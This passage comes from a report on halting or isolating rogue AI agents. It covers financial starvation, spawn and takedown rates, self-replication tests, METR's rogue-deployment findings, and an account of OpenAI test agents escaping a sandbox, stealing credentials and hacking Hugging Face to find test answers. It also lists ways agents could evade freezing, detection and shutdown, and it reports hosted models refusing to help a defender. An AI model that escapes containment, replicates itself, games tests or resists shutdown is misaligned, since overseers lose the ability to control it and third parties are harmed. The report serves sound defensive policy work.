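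The 40-day figure assumes that the agent must pay the full $60 every day or stop, but many of its costs depend on how much it does. An agent that has spent its savings and still earns $10 a day could run for about four hours a day, if it can keep earning that much in so little time. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only intermittently. The Automaton, the Conway project's agent template, already works a little like this. According to Bankless, it checks its wallet regularly, saves resources when the balance is low and stops at zero. So starvation may first slow the agent down, and an agent with a small steady income might never stop completely.

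### When copies appear faster than others remove them

At level 3, running out of money or losing a host ends one instance but not the lineage, which survives as long as new copies start faster than others shut them down. Qu and colleagues write this condition as:

*λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)*

In another invented example, a lineage has 20 instances. Each starts new instances at an average rate of 0.10 a day and is removed at an average rate of 0.08 a day, so the lineage grows by about 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. If the rate of starting new instances falls to 0.05 a day, the lineage shrinks by about 3% a day, and after about 100 days the average number of instances is down to one.

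Isolation can cause that fall in the spawn rate because copying costs money. Suppose each instance earns $60 a day, spends $50, and must save $100 to set up a copy. The $10 daily surplus pays for a copy every ten days, a rate of 0.10. If isolation cuts earnings to $55, the instance can afford a copy only every 20 days, and the rate drops to 0.05. An 8% fall in earnings has made a growing population shrink, even though every instance still makes a profit.

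This works only if the takedowns continue. Without them, the same fall in earnings would slow the lineage's growth but not reverse it. Faster takedowns would also be enough without any isolation. At a removal rate of 0.08 a day, an instance survives 12.5 days on average. If investigators cut that to less than ten days, the lineage would shrink even at its original spawn rate.

Chance also matters, especially when a lineage is small. If each instance copies itself and gets shut down independently of the others, a lineage that starts with one instance at the original rates has an 80% chance of eventually dying out. A lineage that starts with 20 has about a 1% chance. The shrinking lineage has roughly a two-thirds chance of being gone by day 100 and a 95% chance by about day 166.

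Investigators who stop early may have to start again. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a blog post from March 2026, describes the case of the malicious program Emotet. Authorities in eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

How the copies hold their money also affects how easy they are to starve. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, freezing that wallet cuts off funds to every copy. If each copy has its own wallet, somebody has to find and freeze every one. In a mixed arrangement, each copy pays its costs from its own wallet and sends part of any surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. Freezing the shared wallet would take away the developer's profit but leave the copies running.

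Qu and colleagues expect the shared and mixed arrangements to appear first, because developers can make money from them. That would help investigators at first, but a developer who wanted the agents to survive could choose separate wallets.

### Agents made of small text files

Copying an agent can be much easier than copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* explains that a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, contain everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of the agent's software is free to download. In the post's example, a woman named Alice tells her agent to copy itself while she sleeps. The agent uses her login to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its files to the server and starts the new instance.

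The files take about a second to upload, but they contain no model, so every copy needs access to one. That makes this kind of agent easier to starve than one with its own weights. The post lists four ways to shut an agent down, and the table compares how they affect each kind.

| Route | Agent that uses a hosted model | Agent that runs open weights | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts shut down its servers | Halts the copies on those servers | Also halts them, and fewer hosts have suitable machines | The agent hides, or runs on a network with no single host |
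| Model providers refuse it | Stops it making decisions until it finds another provider | No effect | The agent disguises its requests or changes models |
| Payment firms cut off its money | Stops it when a model or server bill is due | Stops it when a server bill is due | The agent moves to a new token before anyone blocks the old one |
| Someone uses a security flaw in its software | Could halt every copy with that flaw | Could also halt every copy with that flaw | Developers often fix flaws quickly |

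All four routes require somebody to notice the agent first. The agent looks to a host like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. The post recommends that hosts look for servers that often contact model providers, but many honest companies run servers like that.

An agent can also use an open-weight model without running it itself. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) reports that Venice.ai sells access to such models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. This makes an agent harder to isolate. A developer that keeps its weights private can tell every reseller to refuse the agent, but once weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can sell access, and the agent needs only one willing seller.

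In March 2026, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long periods. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicted that more models, including open ones, would soon be able to. If that happens, refusals by the leading AI companies will still make a harmful agent less capable or more expensive to run, but they are less likely to stop it.

### What agents could earn by late 2026

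Whether isolation can starve an agent depends partly on how close the agent was to breaking even before it was isolated. Qu and colleagues considered agents poor earners, citing the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects such as animations and floor plans. The best agent had completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard.

That figure is badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's own comparisons as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

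A high score doesn't guarantee a profit. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the average value of a project as about $633 and the median as $200. If an agent gets paid only for work that meets the standard, and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its expected pay per project is:

| Success rate | Average project ($633) | Median project ($200) |
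|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

If a project costs the full $150, Fable 5 would lose money on both the average project and the median one. Fable 5.2 would profit on the average project but lose money on the median one. It would do best to seek large jobs, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer. The cost could also be well under $150, because that was the limit.

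An agent can run longer on the same money if it uses a cheaper model. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using that model as an engineer at under $6 an hour, or $144 a day. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5. With $2,000 and no income, an agent could run for about 14 days at $6 an hour or 83 days at $1. The cheaper model would probably also earn less.

The index is a better guide to whether an agent can do the work than to whether it can support itself financially. Scale Labs left out projects that involve dealing directly with a client, and the agents did not have to find customers or collect payment. Isolation disrupts these parts of a business. For example, an agent that can draw an excellent floor plan earns nothing from it if every freelance site has closed its account.

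The best models also don't reliably meet an employer's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none performed as well as Epoch expects its employees to.

### Agents that have tried to pay their own way

Agents' earnings have been mixed. The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, reports spending 2,370 and earning 50 over 79 days, about 2% of its costs. The agent had written dozens of articles and built a small publishing site for other agents, none of which earned money directly. According to a LinkedIn post cited by Qu and colleagues, another agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post before costs. Both reports are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have checked either agent's accounts.

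Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and crypto wallet, is an exception. A BBC headline in 2025 called it a crypto millionaire. With that much money, it could keep running for decades after losing every customer, and only freezing its funds or refusing to sell it computing would have much effect.

Spore.fun, whose agents issue tokens and produce successors, is the closest thing to a real test of starvation. Hu and Fangting report that some of its agents survived under market pressure while others went extinct. No one organized a quarantine, so the case shows that agents can fail for lack of money, but not how many refusals it takes to make one fail.

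Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually a meme coin (a token that people buy mainly for fun or speculation). That leaves them vulnerable to a change in one platform's rules. If a social network banned an agent from promoting its coin, the agent might lose most of its income in a day.

Agents built on OpenClaw have tried to make money through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and many coins of their own. One product on sale was a guide to making money with OpenClaw. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of the agents' attempts fail and some succeed, but that the successes are hard to separate from hype.

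### Surviving without earning

An agent that gets its computing free can't lose it by failing to pay. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several services with free hosting, including Hugging Face, Oracle Cloud and Render. These would be enough to host an agent made of text files, but it would still have to pay for a model. Its owner may have left it a way to pay, such as a credit card number or a browser logged in to a payment service.

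Stolen computing is a more serious problem. An agent that runs on hijacked machines and uses somebody else's account with a model provider has almost no costs, so it can survive without customers and isolation won't starve it. The victims have to find the intruder, cancel the stolen credentials and clean the machines, which is much the same work as halting it.

Donations are harder to prevent, because keeping an agent running is usually legal. One agent is already partly funded this way. Autonomys, a company that sells storage for agents, describes a "Funding Agent" that runs in a sealed virtual machine, holds money from its users in a wallet, and draws on it automatically when its computing credits run low. The contributions are in USDC, so Circle could freeze them, but supporters could send a different currency to another agent of the same kind.

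Donors can even bring back an agent that has stopped. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain never dies and only goes bankrupt, since anyone can restart it decades later by adding money to its wallet. The wallet is more likely to last that long than the agent's files, because a host has no reason to keep the files of a customer who has stopped paying. But 50 kilobytes of text are easy to save elsewhere, and one sympathetic person with a copy could start the agent again, so starvation may stop it only temporarily.

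A large enough gift could remove the need for further donations. In Hu and Long's speculative design, an agent carries out a dead person's wishes and spends no more than the yield on the money that person left it. An agent with costs of $50 a day would need about $365,000 invested at 5% a year. People could not cut off its income by refusing to buy from it, though they could still refuse to sell to it.

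Trade outside the compliant network can also keep an agent running. In the $2,000 example, isolation worked because the agent's remaining customers paid only $10 a day. If it could find buyers elsewhere who paid $60 a day, it would break even despite its higher costs. Buyers of stolen data might well pay that much.

Isolated agents can trade with one another, but this only moves money around the group. Suppose 20 agents have $2,000 each and each pays outside suppliers $50 a day. They can lend to one another to keep the most useful members running longest, but together they have $40,000 and lose $1,000 a day. The group will run out of money in 40 days unless some agents shut down or earn money from outsiders.

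### The harm an agent does while it starves

In the earlier example, the mostly dependent agent would do almost 14,000 units of harm in forty days despite isolation, nearly twice as much as in three days unrestrained. The mostly self-contained agent would do about 87,000 in the same forty days. Investigators with a good chance of finding the machine within a few days would be unwise to stop searching and wait for the money to run out.

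The agent may also behave worse as it gets poorer. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to earn a steady income may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. Isolation could push the agent toward illegal work, because honest customers are usually the first to stop buying. Training a model to respect the law should make this less likely, though Qu and colleagues doubt training can prevent it completely.

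With many agents, the effect can build up even if no single agent changes its behaviour. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the process to evolution. Copies differ slightly because agents edit their own files, and those best at finding resources and spreading leave the most successors. A weak quarantine that lasts for months would starve the agents that depended on honest customers and leave the ones that had learned to steal computing power or support themselves through crime.

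## Harms that only a halt would end, and what a halt takes

An agent that runs on stolen computers doesn't pay for its computing, so isolation can't shut it down by cutting off its funds. It may also be doing harm that doesn't require anyone's cooperation. To end that harm, somebody has to stop the agent and every copy that could continue it.

### Why refusal leaves some harms untouched

The victim of a break-in has no chance to refuse. Its computer accepts a stolen password because the password is correct, or a flaw in its software lets the intruder run unauthorized commands.

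A successful intruder can also take resources that other parties refuse to sell it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents stored stolen credentials in an account that belonged to another service's customer. They also launched part of the attack from a server that someone else was renting, and neither customer had consented.

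An agent needs even less from outside to do dangerous work on hardware it already controls. With a downloaded model, it could spend weeks searching a popular free program for security flaws without sending a message. It would need only electricity, and the electricity company knows only how much the customer uses. The flaws do no damage until the agent exploits them or passes them on, and cutting the machine's internet connection could prevent both for a while. But the banks, shops and websites that refuse the agent don't control that connection.

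Copying is similar. If an agent copies its weights to a machine it has broken into, the copy needs nothing further from the original. If everyone refuses to deal with the original an hour later, the copy is already running elsewhere, and nobody has yet refused to deal with it.

The remaining case is an action that the agent has already started. A halt ends an action that runs on the agent's own machine, like the two endless background programs that Ash started, but not one that runs elsewhere. In July, the agents planted a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Halting the agents would have stopped the instructions, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program from its servers.

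### How well agents can break into networks

Break-ins by agents have become a much more serious threat during 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on simulated company networks. In April, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

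Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Thesis9 had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing defenders matter more than the missing safeguards, because a real company might notice an intruder in the first hour and shut it out. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for a public chatbot, because anyone who runs their own copy of a model can try to train its safeguards away.

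An agent that uses either Astra model also depends on OpenAI, which can refuse to serve it. Self-contained harm is more likely to come from models with public weights, which are somewhat weaker. On The Last Ones, open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder. Open models also cost less to run. A long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models.

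If the seven-month gap held, an open model could match the Zero Energy results around the middle of 2027, though this is a rough guess. The AI Security Institute has found that the gap is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but warns that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

### Agents that copy their own weights

Copying a whole model to a hacked machine is harder than breaking in. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested both steps together for Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and the agent's software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

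The open models copied their own weights. The agents that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to those models' weights, so they copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model running the agent | Released | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | – | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
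| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of these runs but found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. It refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs. The tests measured whether agents can copy themselves on request, not whether they would do so unprompted.

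The copies could make further copies. In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy broke into one in Finland, and the next broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it with the last copy ready to continue.

Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. An unnamed critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compares the test environments to "soft jelly". Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, takes the results much more seriously and warns that a rogue AI able to copy itself to thousands of computers may soon be impossible to shut down.

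The hardware is probably a bigger limitation than the easy targets. Even the smaller Qwen model ran on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and most hacked office computers don't have such a chip. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 54 gigabytes, roughly a million times as much as the text files that define an OpenClaw agent, so transferring it takes longer and is easier to notice.

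Higher success rates would leave defenders much less time. When copies had to start the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6% of runs, a rate at which an instance needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one successor. At 33%, it needs about three. To keep new copies from outnumbering takedowns, defenders would then have to remove each instance before its third attempt instead of its seventeenth.

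Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents spreading on their own. Who started the copies makes little difference to the people trying to stop them, although police can arrest the person responsible if there is one.

### Starting is easier than staying hidden

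An agent that has copied itself still has to avoid being shut down. METR, which tests AI models, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

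80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how an agent could start a small deployment by using an employee's normal permissions to launch an unmonitored computing job. To survive for weeks, it would also have to keep its credentials working, create backups and communicate with them. If anyone investigated, its transcripts, billing records and network logs would all have to be consistent.

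The agents were bad at evading monitoring. Some disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more. METR's tester, David Rein, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models could hardly tell the effective ones from the ineffective ones. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks.

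METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Agents have become better at breaking in since then, but Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from, so that result is weak evidence of whether they could survive an investigation. The July incident is more informative, though OpenAI had started those agents itself and they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. They got away with a great deal for weeks, even though OpenAI's monitoring had detected some of it. But OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of an alert on 19 July, which suggests that METR's conclusion still held then.

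### A network boundary that failed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models away from real systems. This isolation was a kind of quarantine, but it depended on software instead of on other people's refusals, and agents that are good at hacking can attack software.

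The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's technical report shows how long it took to stop them completely:

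| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds a serious breach, takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI links its agents to the attack, stops the tests and blocks them from running again. |
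| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked its weights. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down. |

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face separately protected itself by closing the two routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its credentials. The agents' known activity there had ended by 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The repairs made Hugging Face safer, but OpenAI had to stop the agents to protect anyone else they might attack.

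Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried to use hosted models, including Anthropic's Opus, against the attack. The models refused because their guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. This slowed the defenders down, and Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead.

Stopping one group of agents did not prevent others from using what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the same internal service, without needing help from the agents that had left it there.

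In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, security specialist Joshua Saxe suggests that OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from all other networks, though he acknowledges that he doesn't know how it was set up. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What a full halt takes

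OpenAI owned the machines, held the weights and employed the people responding, and it still needed nine days after stopping the tests to find the last version of the model. People trying to halt an agent in an open network usually have none of these advantages. They have to find every instance, reach each machine, obtain the legal power to stop it and prevent anyone from starting the agent again.

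Halting a lineage requires finding every instance. If there are 20 instances and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find all 20 is only 36%. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

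Governments could make the search easier by tracking AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what a coordinated worldwide halt to dangerous AI development would require. Stopping one agent is a much smaller task, but many of the same tools would help. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or restricting the chips inside them, for example with kill switches. But chips that report their own location and ways to monitor home computers don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

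If the world waits until AI has caused substantial harm, their plan begins with an emergency response, followed by global monitoring of AI chips. This could mean shutting the chips off completely or allowing only work that inspectors can verify. They warn that the hardware will get harder to track the longer governments wait.

Once someone knows where an instance is running, stopping it can be easy. Hosts can shut down the server, and anyone in the building can pull out a cable. If the host refuses, authorities might try to cut the building's electricity, but most large data centres have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which data centres kept running after losing their connection to the grid.

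The agent may also interfere with a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or threaten the people who would order one, or break into the computers that would carry it out.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national emergency, but they probably wouldn't in the paper's example of an agent that breaks into a few hundred organizations.

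A court can also give orders only to people within its jurisdiction. An American judge could order a data centre in Virginia to stop an instance but would need Finland's help to stop a copy there. Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and pay too little attention to how to carry out the decision.

To prevent a restart, OpenAI moved the models' saved versions to restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began changing the encryption keys. This works when one company holds all the weights, but if an agent uses a public model, anyone with its saved files can restart it.

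The return of the malicious program Emotet shows how hard a lasting halt can be, even after a successful operation. Police took over its servers in January 2021 and used them to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. By November it was spreading again, partly because another malicious program, TrickBot, was installing it on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

Police could clean so many machines at once because Emotet took its instructions from a limited set of servers. If each copy of an agent runs its own model, there may be no shared server to take over, so investigators might have to find and clean each machine separately.

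Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be designed to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Withholding the messages could halt an agent on any such chip, even if nobody knew where the chip was. But the chips already in use would need replacing or modifying, and whoever controlled the messages could also shut down everyone else's computers.

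### Stopping an AI system everywhere at once

If a lineage had spread around the world and threatened human survival, finding its instances one by one might take too long. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

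| Option | Intended effect | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids on the ground | Buildings protect the equipment inside, people lose their own power and communications, and other countries may retaliate |
| A global internet shutdown | The AI system can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | The internet has too many alternative routes, and essential services depend on it |
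| Specialized AI tools | Some take up the computing power that the system needs, and others find and delete it | The tools are speculative and might get out of control themselves |

The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would affect a huge area but would be strong over only a small part of it. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Even there, a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field inside it tenfold. To another nuclear power, the attack would look like the start of a nuclear war.

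The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

The system that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier to attack, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, since other computers store recent copies of the records. An AI system could also save the addresses and keep using them.

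Even a successful internet shutdown would only quarantine the agent. Instances with electricity and their own model could keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning before a crisis and, above all, preventing such a system from spreading.

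### Whether local stops are enough

Vermeer is much more optimistic about smaller incidents. In September 2026, he told Hall that a global stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do" but that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. If people know where a system is running, he said, a cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial".

The known cases support him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched it off at any time. Palisade's copies spread across three continents, but only to machines the researchers had prepared. No agent has been confirmed to have spread on its own through computers whose owners had not agreed to take part, although one that succeeded might be hard to detect.

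Vermeer's argument also assumes that someone will use the switch. He told Hall that companies have little incentive to use one, even when it is trivial to build, because shutting down a system is costly and can put them behind their competitors. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its on-call staff didn't think it was necessary.

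## Choosing between isolation and a halt when the facts are uncertain

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test before they knew what the agents were doing. They let it continue, which proved to be a mistake, but a company that stopped work at every alert would get little done. Mark Nitzberg warned Hall that people may have to decide whether to use a kill switch before they have all the information. In an open network, people will often know even less than OpenAI did, perhaps only that someone has complained about a wallet address.

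### How sure to be before acting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspicious agent will do 10 units of harm if it is harmful and nobody acts. Suppose also that halting it is possible and would prevent all 10. Halting a harmless agent would do 20 units of harm, because its customers would lose the service and it might permanently lose unfinished work. Isolating a harmless agent would do only 1 unit of harm, since others can start dealing with it again.

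Let *p* be the probability that the agent is harmful. If isolation prevents 9 of the 10 units, the average loss from each choice is:

- Doing nothing: *10p*
- Isolating: *1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1*
- Halting: *20 × (1 − p)*

Isolation is the best choice when *p* is between 10% and 95%. Doing nothing is better below that range, and halting is better above it.

If most of the harm is self-contained and isolation prevents only 1 of the 10 units, the average loss from isolating rises to *1 + 8p*. Isolation then becomes worthwhile when *p* reaches 50%, and a halt when *p* reaches about 68%.

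More generally, let *H* be the harm a harmful agent would do, *e* the share of it that isolation prevents, *I* the cost of wrongly isolating and *K* the cost of wrongly halting. The thresholds are:

*Isolate above I ÷ (I + eH)*

*Halt above (K − I) ÷ (K − I + (1 − e)H)*

The table applies these formulas to some variations. Unless otherwise noted, the harm is 10 and the wrongful costs are 1 and 20.

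| Situation | Isolate above | Halt above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation prevents 9 of 10 units | 10% | 95% |
| Isolation prevents 1 of 10 units | 50% | 68% |
| Either of these is equally likely | 17% | 79% |
| Isolation prevents 900 of 1,000 units | 0.1% | 16% |
| Isolation prevents 1 of 10 units, and a wrongful halt costs only 5 | Never | 33% |

When nobody knows what kind of harm the agent does, the thresholds for isolating or halting it fall between those for the two kinds of harm. Much greater harm justifies acting on much weaker evidence. If a wrongful halt would do little damage and isolation would barely reduce the harm, it makes sense to halt the agent without isolating it first.

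OpenAI now does something similar. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that its responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule is sensible for a company that owns the machines and can restart the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

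### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an agent is harmful is hard to estimate, and people tend to overestimate it after an alarm. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful agents and 1% of harmless ones. Because harmless agents are far more common, a flagged agent has only about an 8% chance of being harmful. That is below the 10% needed to justify isolation when 10 units of harm are at stake, even if isolation would prevent nine of them.

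A second independent alarm raises the probability to about 89%, and a third to 99.9%. If isolation prevents most of the harm, two alarms justify isolating the agent and three justify halting it. If isolation prevents little of it, two alarms are enough to justify a halt.

The lack of an alarm doesn't prove much either. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

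Knowing that an attack is real may not be enough to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else.

### Side effects of isolating and halting

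In the example, a wrongful halt is twenty times as bad as wrongful isolation, which may exaggerate the difference. A clinic that books appointments through an agent loses its bookings either way. Isolation is easier to reverse, because the agent keeps its memory and can carry on once people lift the isolation. But if a host pauses the agent and saves its state, a halt is almost as easy to reverse.

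Isolation can also do permanent damage if it lasts. An honest agent with $500 and costs of $50 a day would run out of money in ten days.

People who rely on an agent may need some of its work to continue. When ending all of an agent's authority would cause significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing that authority instead, with notice periods the parties agree on beforehand. The clinic's agent could then keep access to the calendar but lose access to payments. This is easier to arrange for a company's agent than for one with no known owner.

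Isolation can usually start sooner than a halt, since each party can refuse to deal with the agent as soon as it gets a warning, and nobody has to find the machine. NVIDIA says Sentry, its hardware design for this purpose, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. In an open network, however, some parties will refuse within minutes and others will take days.

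The agent may notice those first refusals. Cyber Defense Magazine (2014) warned that quarantining a system alerts a human attacker that the organization suspects an attack. The attacker may then lie dormant or change methods. An agent can get the same warning by looking itself up on a public blocklist. A sudden halt gives an instance no time to react, though other copies may notice that it has stopped communicating.

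Both responses can destroy evidence. An isolated agent can delete its own records, and ending its process erases anything stored only in the computer's working memory. Huntress' *Malware Incident Response Plan* therefore recommends suspending malicious processes instead of terminating them. *SoK* adds that investigators should save an agent's conversation history and memory as well as the usual logs. If the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, switching it off might destroy the only copy of its private key, which would leave its victims unable to recover the money in its wallet.

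Investigators sometimes want an attacker to keep going so they can gather evidence. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that some organizations do this by redirecting attackers into a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a real system. It advises them to talk to their lawyers first.

Finally, isolation, unlike a halt, can move harm to people outside the compliant network. If the large ticket sites refuse a fraudulent seller, the seller may find buyers on small sites that never received the warning. Suppose isolation prevents 9 units of harm inside the network but pushes 6 of them onto outsiders. The net reduction is only 3 units, so the threshold for isolating rises from 10% to 25%, and the threshold for halting falls from 95% to 73%. The network's own records would not show the displaced harm, so isolation would look 90% effective to its members.

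### Who has the right to act

A shop, or any other party, can usually stop dealing with an agent without anyone's permission, even on weak evidence. But a contract may require notice, and competitors who agree to refuse a rival may break competition law.

Breaking into someone else's machine to stop an agent without the owner's consent or legal authority is a crime in most countries, even if the agent is robbing people. A victim can ask the host to stop the agent, and the host can do so under its own terms of service. If the host refuses, the victim needs the police or a court, which requires more evidence and time.

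Consent can also come in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that someone who has authorized an agent to act for them can end the relationship at common law by revoking that authority, without the agent's cooperation. Hosts could similarly require every customer to accept a right to suspend suspicious agents. An agent trying to avoid suspension would prefer a host without such a clause.

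### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make some American companies keep the ability to halt their AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

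After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the incident. Serious incidents include an AI system unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, hiding its actions from monitoring, or interfering with a lawful shutdown. The company would have to save the model's weights and records as evidence and notify users where practicable. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

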